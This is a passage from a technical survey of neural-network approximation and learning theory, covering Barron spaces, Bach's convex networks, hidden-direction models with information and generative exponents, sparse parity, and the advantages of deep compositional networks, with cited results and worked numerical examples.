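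The power of N is 1/2 for every d. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 with C_f = 10 and d = 100 takes about two billion examples and 10,000 units, compared with the 10^102 examples estimated earlier for a general Lipschitz function of 100 variables. Two billion examples is a lot for such modest accuracy, but it is feasible to collect that many.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best network, and Barron could simplify only part of that task. Lee Jones had shown that one can build the approximation one unit at a time, and Barron refined the argument. Let e be the current squared error and b the largest size of a unit. Each step multiplies the current network by a factor α and adds a new unit with weight 1 − α. By an averaging argument like Maurey's, some unit reduces the error to at most α²e + (1 − α)²b². The best choice of α makes this b²e/(b² + e), so each new unit increases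 1/e by at least 1/b². After n units the error is at most b²/n, the same rate as before.

Each step therefore searches over the weights of one unit instead of all n. The objective still has many local minima in d dimensions, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably minimizes it in time polynomial in d. He summarizes the method as avoiding the curse of dimensionality in accuracy but not in computational complexity.

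### Two classes under one name

Schavemaker (2025) notes in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* that researchers use the name "Barron space" for two classes of functions. One is the Fourier version, which contains the functions with finite C_f. Variants replace |ω| in C_f with (1 + |ω|)^s, so a larger s penalises high frequencies more heavily.

The other is the integral version, which starts from the units themselves. It contains every function that is a weighted integral of units,

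f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b),

where μ assigns positive and negative weights with a finite total size. The norm of f is the smallest total that works, also known as the variation norm. The usual choice of activation is ReLU^k, σ(u) = max(u, 0)^k, with w of length 1 and b in a bounded interval. This is the step function for k = 0 and the ordinary ReLU for k = 1. Maurey's argument applies to this version directly, because it begins with f as an average of units. The Fourier transform is then just one way to find such an average.

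The two definitions are not equivalent. According to *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021), a finite Fourier norm with s = k + 1 guarantees a finite integral norm for ReLU^k. For ordinary ReLU units this means s = 2, and Schavemaker cites a proof that a finite C_f, which corresponds to s = 1, does not guarantee this.

A function can have a small integral norm without having a small C_f. A single ReLU unit has an integral norm of at most 1, but its kink makes C_f infinite, since functions with finite C_f have continuous slopes. The majority function is a similar example for step units.

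The two classes are close in size. Siegel and Xu compare how fast the error falls as the number of bits m used to describe a function grows. For the Fourier version with s = k + 1, the error falls like m^(−1/2−(k+1)/d), up to logarithms, and for the integral version it falls like m^(−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)). With ReLU units and 100 variables, the exponents are −0.52 and −0.515.

### The exact rate for ReLU networks

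Maurey's argument gives a root-mean-square error of order n^(−1/2). It ignores the fact that units with similar weights compute similar functions, so independent draws are wasteful. One can instead divide the set of possible units into about n small cells and draw from each cell separately, which leaves only the variation within a cell as a source of error. Yuly Makovoz used this idea to improve the exponent for step units, and Bach later improved it further for ReLU units. Siegel and Xu settled the question for every k. On functions of bounded variation norm, the best error of a network with n ReLU^k units is of order

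n^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)).

The extra term comes from how smoothly a unit depends on its weights. The direction w and the shift b have d degrees of freedom, so dividing the weight space into n cells gives each a width of about n^(−1/d). In mean square, a ReLU^k unit depends on its weights with smoothness k + 1/2. Interpolating between units in the same cell therefore reduces the remaining variation by a factor of n^(−(k+1/2)/d), which multiplies Maurey's n^(−1/2).

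To prove the lower bound, Siegel and Xu construct so many nearly orthogonal functions inside the class that no short description can distinguish them all. The bound applies to networks whose total output weight stays below a fixed limit, and it still holds if the limit applies only to each output weight separately.

With two variables, ReLU networks reach a rate of n^(−1.25), a large gain over Maurey's n^(−0.5). With 100 variables the rate is n^(−0.515), and at a million units the gain is a factor of about 1.2. Siegel and Xu caution that the constants in their bounds may be quite large, whereas Barron's theorem gives an explicit constant. In high dimensions, the simple sampling argument therefore gives a rate close to the best possible, and its bound may be more informative at realistic network sizes.

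A 2026 result covers functions whose fine detail occupies little space. Besov classes measure smoothness s through an average of the p-th power of the function's detail at each scale, and a p below 1 permits sharp features if they are concentrated in small regions. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU Neural Networks on Critical Besov Classes*, takes s = k + d/p, the lowest smoothness at which the whole class has a bounded variation norm. For d ≥ 3 and p < 1, the exponent for the root-mean-square error, up to logarithms, is the smaller of

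(k + d/2)/(d − 1) and (k + d/2 + 1/p − 1/2)/d.

As p approaches 1, the second expression approaches the exponent of Siegel and Xu. Lowering p improves the rate until the first expression determines it, because n units can cover the (d − 1)-dimensional sphere of directions only to a limited density. With ReLU units and three variables, the exponent lies between 1 and 1.25, compared with 2/3 for piecewise linear functions on a mesh of evenly shaped cells. With 100 variables, it stays close to 0.515. Wang's theorem concerns the best possible network, and Wang explicitly leaves training and computation out of the comparison.

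### Whether the rate defeats the curse

A rate of n^(−1/2) in any dimension appears to escape the curse of dimensionality. Metric entropy gives a way to compare the size of the Barron class with the sizes of smooth function classes.

Suppose that every function with r square-integrable derivatives, and with those derivatives within a fixed bound, had a variation norm below some constant. The smooth class would then lie inside a Barron class, and any list of functions that approximates every member of the Barron class would also approximate every smooth function. With m bits, the best worst-case error is of order m^(−r/d) for the smooth class and m^(−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)) for the Barron class. The smaller class cannot have the larger error, so

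r/d ≥ 1/2 + (2k+1)/(2d), or r ≥ (d + 2k + 1)/2.

For ReLU units and 100 variables, the smoothness order r must be at least 51.5, so even fifty derivatives do not guarantee that a target belongs to the Barron class. This is consistent with Barron's own sufficient condition, under which continuous partial derivatives up to order 52 guarantee a finite constant for 100 variables, though the constant may still be exponentially large.

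Mao and Xu conclude that the dimension-free rate comes from the small size of the target class and not from an intrinsic advantage of neural networks. They support this with a theorem about networks whose hidden units have fixed weights, spread evenly over all directions and shifts, so that only the output weights are adjusted. On functions with (d + 2k + 1)/2 derivatives, such a network reaches the same rate, n^(−1/2−(2k+1)/(2d)), as a fully adjustable network on the Barron class. For targets this smooth in the classical sense, adjusting the hidden units does not improve the exponent.

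Schavemaker reaches a similar conclusion by redefining smoothness. Under the classical rate n^(−s/d), a rate of n^(−1/2) would suggest a smoothness s of d/2, but Barron functions need far fewer ordinary derivatives than that, as Schavemaker concedes. Schavemaker therefore defines a different scale of smoothness, using derivatives along the radius and spherical harmonics, which are the analogue of Fourier waves on a sphere. Schavemaker then proves that every function in the Fourier version of the Barron space is smooth in this new sense, and that functions smooth in this sense are integrals of units. On this account, Barron functions obey the classical rule when smoothness is measured on the new scale. The inclusions are a real result, but in practice one still has to find out whether a given target has this kind of smoothness.

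Neither argument shows that the Barron class is interchangeable with a class of very smooth functions, because two classes can need equally many bits and still contain quite different functions. A single ReLU unit of 100 variables has fewer than 1.5 square-integrable derivatives, far below 51.5, but it belongs to the Barron class with a norm of at most 1. So does every weighted average of such units, however many directions it has kinks in.

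Functions fixed in advance approximate these members of the Barron class badly. Siegel and Xu prove that with any n such functions, the worst-case error over the class is at least of order n^(−(2k+1)/(2d)), without the 1/2 that appears in the exponent for adjustable networks. With ReLU units and 100 variables, this is n^(−0.015), so halving the error takes about 10^20 times as many fixed functions, whereas an adjustable network needs about four times as many units. The evenly spread network of Mao and Xu is also a fixed set of functions, so the same lower bound applies to it when the targets include functions with kinks.

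Two methods with the same convergence rate can also differ greatly at realistic sizes. Barron observed that a classical expansion reaches a squared error of order 1/n on functions with d/2 square-integrable derivatives, the same rate as the network. But the expansion uses m^d terms for a resolution of m per coordinate, so with 100 variables even m = 2 takes about 10^30 terms. Barron's bound for the network holds for any number of units n, and it is useful once n exceeds (2rC_f)².

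The network's advantage over fixed functions depends on placing the hidden units in the right directions. In Barron's proof, those directions are drawn at random from the density p(ω), which is proportional to |ω||f̂(ω)|. A learner who has only examples does not know f̂ and has to find the directions from the data.

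## Bach's convex neural networks and the search for hidden directions

A learner can avoid choosing directions by starting with a network that contains every possible unit. Training then only has to set each unit's weight. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this idea in 2006, and Bach analyzed its statistical properties in a 2014 paper on convex neural networks, published in a journal in 2017.

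### A convex problem with infinitely many units

The squared loss of a shallow network is not convex in the input weights, so gradient descent can stop at a poor local minimum. Bach replaces the sum over m units with an integral over all units, as in the integral version of the Barron class, where μ gives each unit its weight. The function f is linear in μ and the squared loss is convex in f, so the loss is convex in μ and every local minimum is global. To limit overfitting, Bach caps the total size of the weights at δ, which keeps the problem convex. With this cap and n examples, some best solution uses at most n units, though these are not known in advance.

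The Frank–Wolfe algorithm adds hidden units one at a time, like the greedy method that Barron refined. At each step it picks the unit whose outputs on the training inputs correlate most strongly with the network's current errors. After t steps, the gap to the best solution is at most of order δ²/t.

The search for the next unit takes the most computation. A step unit divides the inputs by a hyperplane, so the best step unit is the hyperplane that separates positive errors from negative ones with the smallest weighted number of mistakes. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have no known ones. Even an approximate answer is hard to find. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that some hyperplane classifies almost perfectly from samples on which every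 hyperplane does little better than random guessing. The search is NP-hard for ReLU units too. The convex formulation removes the bad local minima, but a single step of the algorithm may take exponential time.

### The spaces F1 and F2

Bach calls the integral version of the Barron class F1 and writes γ₁(f) for the variation norm. F2 is a smaller set that comes from penalising squared weights. Let τ be the uniform probability distribution over all units, and write f with a density p relative to τ:

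f(x) = ∫ p(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dτ(w, b).

Then γ₁(f) is the smallest possible value of ∫ |p| dτ, and γ₂(f)² is the smallest possible value of ∫ p² dτ. The average of |p| never exceeds the square root of the average of p², so γ₁ is at most γ₂ and F1 contains F2.

Learning in F2 is computationally easy. It is a kernel method, so the learner needs only a formula for the similarity of two inputs and then solves a standard convex problem. Alternatively, the learner can draw m hidden units at random and fit only the output weights. The result approaches the kernel solution at a rate of about 1/√m.

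A single hidden unit shows the difference between the two spaces. In F1 its norm is at most 1, because a weight of 1 on that unit reproduces it exactly. F2 requires a density, which cannot put all its weight on one unit but can spread it evenly over a small region around that unit. If the region contains a fraction q of all units, the density there is 1/q. Then ∫ |p| dτ is 1 for every q, while ∫ p² dτ is 1/q, which grows without limit as the region shrinks. With 100 variables, the units within 30 degrees of a given one make up only about 4 × 10^(−32) of the total, so even this approximation has a root-mean-square weight of about 5 × 10^15. Other densities do not generally help, because spreading the weight over many directions smooths out kinks. A ReLU unit has a kink, so it generally lies outside F2.

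The same reasoning applies to any target f(x) = φ(u·x) that varies only along one unknown direction u. In F1, all the weight can go to units that point along u or −u, so the norm of f is the norm of φ as a function of one variable, whatever the dimension of x. Those units have measure zero under τ, so F2 has no comparable representation. Training in which the hidden units barely move, known as the kernel or lazy regime, has the same limitation as F2 because the network acts as a fixed set of features. In feature learning, the units turn towards the directions that matter.

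### How many examples the F1 method needs

For functions of norm at most δ, Bach bounds the estimation error by a term of order δ/√n, given a loss such as the absolute loss and inputs of bounded length. A Lipschitz target of d variables is in general not in F1, but a function of norm δ in F1 can approximate it with an error of order δ^(−2/(d+1)), up to logarithms. The two errors balance at δ = n^((d+1)/(2(d+3))), which gives a total error of order n^(−1/(d+3)). If the target depends on only s directions, s replaces d in the exponent. The bound still contains a factor of √d, because an input with d bounded coordinates can have a length of order √d.

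The table below gives Bach's bounds on the excess risk, without constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of examples needed under each bound for an excess risk of 0.1 with d = 100, two terms in the sums (k = 2) and two hidden directions (s = 2).

| Target | Bound on excess risk | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/(d+3)) | 10^103 |
| Linear function | d^(1/2) · n^(−1/2) | 10^4 |
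| Network of k ReLU units | k · d^(1/2) · n^(−1/2) | 4 × 10^4 |
| Sum of k functions, each of one direction | k · d^(1/2) · n^(−1/4) | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| Function of s unknown directions | d^(1/2) · n^(−1/(s+3)) | 10^10 |

A single method attains all five bounds if the learner picks a suitable δ. The learner doesn't need to know in advance that the target is linear or that it has two hidden directions. A better method would hardly help in the first row, since the packing argument shows that any method needs about 10^100 examples there.

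Bach also studies a version that penalises the sum of the absolute input weights. If the target depends on only a few of the original variables, the bound then depends on d only through a power of log d, so there can be far more variables than examples.

### What remains exponential

For Lipschitz targets, Bach's construction with m ReLU units has a worst-case error of order m^(−1/d), up to a logarithmic factor, so the number of units needed for a given error still grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Bach cites lower bounds from DeVore and colleagues for approximating such targets and from von Luxburg and Bousquet for learning them.

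The second negative result concerns which functions belong to F1 and F2. A function belongs to F2, and therefore to F1, if its derivatives are bounded up to an order of about d/2, which is 52 for ReLU units and 100 variables. This condition is similar to Barron's. Bach shows that it is nearly tight for F2 by constructing functions outside F2 that have 51 bounded derivatives, but the construction does not carry over to F1.

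The bounds in the table also assume that the learner can solve the convex problem. Finding a unit within a constant factor of the best one at each step would be enough, but that is also NP-hard. Bach tried to replace the search with semidefinite programs, which are convex problems solvable in polynomial time, but the resulting estimators needed exponentially many examples. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm attains the F1 bounds.

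### One hidden direction in Gaussian data

Later work studied how to find hidden directions when the inputs are simple. In a Gaussian single-index model, the d coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, and y = g(u·x) plus noise, where u is an unknown unit vector and g is the link function. The projection z = u·x is therefore also standard normal. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, put the information limit for finding u to within ε at about d/ε² examples. A learner could reach this limit by testing every direction on a fine grid, but the number of grid points is exponential in d.

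The method that takes the least computation is to average y·x over the sample. The expected value of this average is E[g′(z)]·u, so about d examples are enough to estimate u when the slope of g is not zero on average, as for g(z) = tanh(z). For g(z) = z², the average slope is zero, but the learner can average the matrix y(xxᵀ − I), whose expected value is E[g″(z)]·uuᵀ, and take its leading eigenvector. Both methods fail for g(z) = z³ − 3z, because E[g′(z)] = E[3z² − 3] and E[g″(z)] = E[6z] are zero.

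The general rule uses the Hermite polynomials, which for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, up to scaling. Any two of them are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. The information exponent l of a link function is the lowest degree, starting from 1, of a Hermite polynomial that correlates with it. It is 1 for tanh(z), 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

This number controls how long gradient descent takes. Suppose the learner knows g and trains a single unit g(θ·x) to find u. By symmetry, the expected loss depends only on the overlap m = θ·u, and near m = 0 its slope is proportional to m^(l−1). A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and l = 3, the overlap is 0.01 and the slope is of order 10^(−4), which is easily lost in the sampling noise. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved in 2021 that online stochastic gradient descent,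 which uses each example once, needs about d^(l−1) examples when l is at least 3, d log d when l = 2, and d when l = 1. They analyzed a simplified version that keeps θ on a sphere. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) explains that most of these examples are used in the initial search, and that learning is quick once the overlap is substantial. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a matching lower bound of about d^(max(l−1, 1)) steps for standard stochastic gradient descent with a loss that measures only the correlation between prediction and label.

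Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) show in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that running online gradient descent on a smoothed loss reduces the number of examples needed to about d^(l/2). For z³ − 3z and d = 10,000, the number falls from 10^8 to 10^6, ignoring constants. No polynomial-time algorithm that uses the labels only through averages of y·h(x) can do better.

### Transforming the labels

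About d examples are nevertheless enough for z³ − 3z, because a learner can transform the labels first. Without noise, z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², so the label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2. The learner can keep only the examples with labels above 2, about 2.3 per cent of the sample, and average their inputs. Apart from sampling noise, this average is about 2.37 along u and zero in every direction perpendicular to u. With d = 10,000, about 78,000 examples leave some 1,800 above the threshold, and their average has an overlap of about 0.7 with u. The plain average of y·x lacks this signal because the examples with labels between −2 and 2 cancel it exactly.

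*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that the same cancellation holds back ordinary gradient descent on polynomial links. Let ζₛ(y) be the average of the s-th Hermite polynomial of z over all inputs that share the label y. The function ζₛ may well be non-zero for small s, but the average of y·ζₛ(y) is zero for every s below the information exponent.

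Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent k as the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels. Equivalently, k is the smallest degree for which ζₖ(y) is nonzero for some labels. For a polynomial link of any degree, k is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise.

For the link g(z) = z²·exp(−z²), the generative exponent is 4. Every label below the maximum comes from two values of t = z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probability of each value is proportional to 1/|t − 1|, because the other factors combine into a power of the label, which is the same for both. The average of t − 1 is therefore proportional to −1 + 1 = 0 at every label, so no transformation of the label correlates with z² − 1. The odd-degree Hermite polynomials also average to zero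 at every label, because g is even. The fourth-degree polynomial is the first whose average is not always zero.

This table compares four links, ignoring constants and, except in one entry, logarithms. The last column gives the best result that any efficient algorithm based on averages can achieve.

| Link g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online gradient descent | Smoothed loss | Best efficient |
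|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | d log d | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d^(3/2) | d |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d² |

The difference between the two exponents can be arbitrarily large. For example, the Hermite polynomial of degree 20 has an information exponent of 20 and a generative exponent of 2.

Neural networks can benefit from transformed labels without anyone designing the transformation. With the squared loss, the gradient on a fresh example depends only linearly on the label y. After one step on that example, the weights contain a multiple of y·x, so the gradient for a second step on it depends on y non-linearly. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) belongs to this line of work. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), using each example twice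 reduces the number of examples needed to about d^(max(k−1, 1)), which is roughly proportional to d for every polynomial target. This requires suitable hyperparameters, and with the wrong learning rate the number of examples needed again depends on the information exponent.

For quadratic links, no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent below 2, but reusing examples can still help. A single pass needs about d log d examples because escaping the random start takes time of order log d. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that gradient descent on the whole sample at every step does better than a single pass.

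### Algorithms that use only averages

The lower bounds behind these exponents apply to statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) and receives only the average of φ over the data distribution, with an error about as large as a sample of n examples would produce. Many practical methods fit this description, including gradient descent on large fresh batches.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that no statistical-query algorithm can find u with polynomially many queries unless n is at least of order d^(k/2). Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about d^(−1/2). The correlation between their data distributions, measured relative to pure noise, depends on the k-th power of that overlap, which is d^(−k/2). A query has a squared error of about 1/n, so it cannot separate the candidates until 1/n falls to about d^(−k/2). They also give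 an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about d^(k/2) examples, so the bound is tight. For z²·exp(−z²) with d = 10,000, the efficient algorithm needs about 10^8 examples, while an algorithm with unlimited computing time would need only on the order of 10^4.

The bound does not cover every fast algorithm. If the labels have no noise and the link is periodic, methods based on lattice reduction, which search for whole-number relations between the data, can find u with fewer examples. A second bound, for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, gives the same power of d. Extending it to all polynomial-time algorithms requires a conjecture that excludes such noise-free algebraic problems.

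Two links with the same generative exponent can also need very different numbers of examples when the signal is weak. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) defines β as the smallest power of the link that correlates with the Hermite polynomial of degree k. For k = 2, the number of examples needed grows like λ^(−β)·d as the signal strength λ, measured relative to the noise, goes to zero. The links z² and z⁴ − 6z² + 3 both have a generative exponent of 2, but β is 1 for z² and 2 for z⁴ − 6z² + 3. At λ = 0.01, the factor λ^(−β) is therefore 100 for z² and 10,000 for the other link.

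With enough running time, an algorithm can learn from a number of examples that doesn't depend on the exponents. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) studies a wide shallow network trained by gradient descent with added random noise. The number of examples it needs grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which is small when the inputs have low-dimensional structure. In ordinary weight space, however, the running time can be exponential. The paper proves polynomial running time only in special settings, where the weights are confined to a curved surface such as a sphere and further assumptions hold. Bach's bounds left the same tradeoff unresolved, in which learning from few examples may require an enormous amount of computation.

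### Several hidden directions

A multi-index model has r hidden directions, and the label depends on their r projections z₁, …, zᵣ. Gradient descent usually finds the directions in stages. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the learner finds the direction of z₁ first, because the first term correlates with z₁ alone. Once z₁ is known, the second term is linear in z₂ with a known coefficient, and once z₂ is also known, the third term is linear in z₃ in the same way. Each stage is as easy as a link with exponent 1. If the target is only z₁z₂z₃, the learner can't make partial progress and must detect a third-degree correlation from the start.

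Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a target as the size of its hardest stage. The staircase target has leap 1, the bare product has leap 3, and z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 2. They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent takes time of about d^(max(leap, 2)), and prove a version of this for a class of functions of Gaussian inputs. The formula agrees with the single-index result, since processing each of the d^(l−1) examples takes about d operations.

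Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, also consider transformations of the label. At each stage, their algorithm treats the directions found so far as part of the label and finds the lowest degree at which any function of this enlarged label reveals a new direction. The highest of these degrees is the generative leap exponent k. About d^(max(1, k/2)) examples are enough, and no low-degree polynomial algorithm can work with a smaller power of d. For polynomials, and for ReLU networks of any depth whose output depends on r directions, k is at most 2, so the number of examples needed is proportional to d.

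Large exponents are also fragile, because for any fixed link with a deterministic label, applying a random linear map to z₁, …, zᵣ makes the exponent at most 2 with probability 1. Hard cases therefore depend on an exact alignment between the directions and the link, though a tiny tilt away from that alignment presumably helps very little, because the new signal is weak.

These results improve on the corresponding row of Bach's table when they apply. For d = 100, s = 2 and an error of 0.1, Bach's figure of 10^10 examples comes from d^(5/2) × ε^(−5). A learner who first finds the two directions needs about d/ε² = 10^4 examples to do so, and then about 10^4 more to fit a Lipschitz function of two variables. Both figures ignore constants, which depend on the link.

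The constants can become very large as r grows. Damian, Lee and Bruna consider the label z₁² + … + zᵣ₋₁² + sign(z₁z₂…zᵣ). The sum of squares quickly reveals the (r − 1)-dimensional space that contains the first r − 1 directions. But rotations within that space leave the sum unchanged, so the learner still does not know the individual directions, which it needs to learn the product term. They conjecture that the number of examples needed grows like d·exp(r) or faster.

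All of these exponents rely on Gaussian inputs, which have no preferred direction. *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) proves that stochastic gradient descent can still recover a hidden direction efficiently for some inputs that lack this symmetry, provided the learner knows the link. Pixels and words are much further from Gaussian than the inputs in such theorems.

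### Sparse parity

Researchers most often use sparse parity as the hard case. Each input consists of d independent random signs, and the label is the product of k of them, but the learner does not know which k. The function is simple to represent because the product depends only on the sum of the k relevant coordinates. It alternates between 1 and −1 as the sum increases, and k ReLU units and a constant can reproduce this pattern.

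A small number of examples is enough to identify the relevant coordinates. With d = 10,000 and k = 5, there are about 8 × 10^17 possible sets of coordinates. Each noiseless example rules out half of the wrong sets on average, so after 80 examples the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is less than one millionth. In general, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), about k log d examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time.

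Averages are almost useless here, because the parities of two different sets are uncorrelated. If h is any function of the input with values between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of the correlations can then exceed a tolerance of τ in size, so an answer of zero rules out at most that many sets. With a million examples, τ is about 0.001, and the learner needs some 8 × 10^11 queries to cover all the sets. Transforming the labels doesn't help either, because any transformation of a two-valued label only shifts and rescales it. For the Gaussian version, sign(z₁…zᵣ), the information and generative exponents are both r, and the efficient algorithm of Damian, Lee and Bruna needs about d^(r/2) examples.

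Gradient descent does learn sparse parities, and it roughly matches the query bound. In a unit that starts with equal weights on all inputs, the gradient for the weight on input i is the average of y·xᵢ times the slope of the activation. If i is relevant, y·xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant signs. Otherwise it is a product of k + 1 signs. The slope depends on the sum of all the inputs, and its correlation with a product of k − 1 signs is about d^(−(k−1)/2). Its correlation with a product of k + 1 signs is smaller by a factor of about d. With about d^(k−1) examples, the sampling noise falls below the larger correlation, and the relevant inputs can be identified. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, prove that a two-layer network learns with this many examples, up to logarithmic factors, when each update uses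 only the sign of the gradient. The number of hidden units is exponential in k but does not depend on d.

Extra hidden units can replace examples. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, give each unit a pool of only s inputs. The signal is of order s^(−(k−1)/2), so about s^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it. The network needs about (d/s)^(k−1) units, up to a logarithm, so that for each relevant input some pool contains all the other relevant ones. The number of units times the number of examples is therefore about d^(k−1) for any s. For d = 10,000 and k = 5, this product is 10^16, and with pools of 100 inputs the network needs about 10^8 units and 10^8 examples. Singh and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible, up to logarithms, for learners whose hidden layer does not change while every gradient measurement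 is zero. Their lower bound counts the independent functions that the initial units compute, since duplicate units don't help. A network that has found the right coordinates needs only about k units, so most of the initial width is needed only for the search.

Some fast algorithms do not rely on averages. For example, Gaussian elimination solves sparse parity in polynomial time when there is no noise, because the problem is then a system of linear equations modulo 2. It fails if even a small fraction of the labels is wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports the common belief that noisy sparse parity takes a number of steps that grows like d to a power proportional to k.

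This belief bears on the question that Bach left open. With random label errors, the target is still a multiple of a parity, which k ReLU units can represent with a total output weight below 2k, not counting the constant. By Bach's bound for such networks, the F1 method needs a number of examples proportional to d times a fixed power of k. A polynomial-time algorithm that attained the F1 bounds for all data would therefore learn noisy parities in time polynomial in d and k. If the common belief is right, no such algorithm exists, and an efficient learner can attain Bach's bounds only for more favourable combinations of target and data.

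## Deep networks and functions built from small parts

A target with a few hidden directions applies one function to a few combinations of the inputs. A compositional function takes many such steps, applying simple functions of a few variables to one another's outputs. A function of eight variables might have the form

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

This computation forms a binary tree. Four parts each take two inputs, two parts combine the four results, and the last part produces the output. A binary tree with d inputs has d − 1 parts. A deep network can have the same shape, with a small group of units for each part.

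### Counting the units

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compared the number of units that shallow and tree-shaped networks need for a worst-case error of ε, when every part has s bounded derivatives. If the activation is smooth and not a polynomial, a shallow network with about q^d units can come arbitrarily close to any polynomial of degree below q in d variables. Such polynomials approximate every s-smooth function with an error of order q^(−s). An error of ε therefore requires q to be about ε^(−1/s), and the network needs on the order of

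ε^(−d/s) units.

This matches the lower bound of DeVore and colleagues for methods whose weights vary continuously with the target.

In the tree-shaped network, each group of units approximates a function of only two variables. By the same count, a group needs about ε^(−2/s) units, and the whole network needs about

(d − 1)·ε^(−2/s) units.

For d = 8, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 10^8 units and the deep network needs 700, ignoring constants. With 1,024 variables, they need 10^1024 and 102,300 units.

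The errors of the parts accumulate on the way up the tree. In the class that Poggio and colleagues use, the slopes of a part with respect to its two inputs add up to at most 1, so each part passes on at most the larger of its two input errors and adds an error ε. After three levels the error is at most 3ε. To keep the total error at 0.1, each part must be accurate to about 0.033, which raises the count from 700 to 6,300.

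The same reasoning works for any graph without loops. A part with t inputs and smoothness s needs about ε^(−t/s) units, so a part can have many inputs if it is smooth enough. For example, |x² − y²| is a Lipschitz function of two variables, which suggests about 10,000 units for an error of 0.01. But it is also the absolute value of a simple polynomial, and the absolute value is a Lipschitz function of one variable, so about 100 units are enough.

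Convolutional networks, a standard architecture for images, have a similar shape because each unit reads only a small patch of the layer below. They also share weights, so units at different positions compute the same function. To test which property matters more, Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network shared weights and the other had separate weights at every position. Both did significantly better than fully connected networks with two and five layers, and Poggio and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the local connections.

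### Whether a shallow network really needs more units

The figure of 10^8 applies to the worst Lipschitz function of eight variables, which may not be a tree function. Some tree functions are easy for shallow networks. For example, the average of eight numbers is a tree of two-variable averages, and one ReLU unit with a suitable shift computes it.

Poggio and colleagues consider it natural to assume that a shallow network needs exponentially many units for other tree functions, since it has no general way to exploit the tree. They also state a theorem meant to prove a gap between deep and shallow networks for smooth compositions. However, its lower bound on the error of a shallow network with N units is about 2^(−N/(d−1)), which soon falls far below the deep network's guaranteed error of order N^(−4/d) as N grows, so both bounds could hold even if shallow networks were better.

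There is a provable gap for steeper functions. The tent function

T(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − 1/2, 0)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying T to its own output L times gives a sawtooth with 2^L straight pieces. A deep network computes it with two ReLU units per layer. A shallow ReLU network with m units has at most m + 1 straight pieces along a line, so it needs at least 2^L − 1 units. For L = 20, this is 1,048,575 units against 40.

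Poggio and colleagues cite a theorem by Matus Telgarsky that extends this kind of gap from exact representation to approximation, and a result by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, who found functions for which the gap is exponential in the number of variables. The sawtooth has slopes of 2^L, so it is far outside the class of trees whose parts have slopes of at most 1. For that class, the advantage of deep networks over shallow ones depends on a proved upper bound for the deep networks and a plausible assumption about the shallow ones.

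### Counting the examples

The unit counts concern approximation error only. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, bounded the error of a network that learns a composition from n noisy examples. The target is a chain of layers, numbered from 0 to q. Each function in layer i depends on at most tᵢ variables and has smoothness sᵢ. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error of the best-fitting network is the largest of

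n^(−2bᵢ/(2bᵢ + tᵢ))

over the layers, where bᵢ is the effective smoothness of layer i:

bᵢ = sᵢ · min(sᵢ₊₁, 1) · … · min(s_q, 1).

This is the usual minimax rate for a function of tᵢ variables, except that later layers can reduce the effective smoothness. Suppose a function in layer i has a bump of width h and height h^s, and a later layer takes a square root, which has smoothness 1/2. The bump then has height h^(s/2) in the output, as if the function in layer i were half as smooth. A later function with smoothness above 1 passes errors on in proportion to their size and leaves the effective smoothness unchanged, so the formula caps each later factor at 1.

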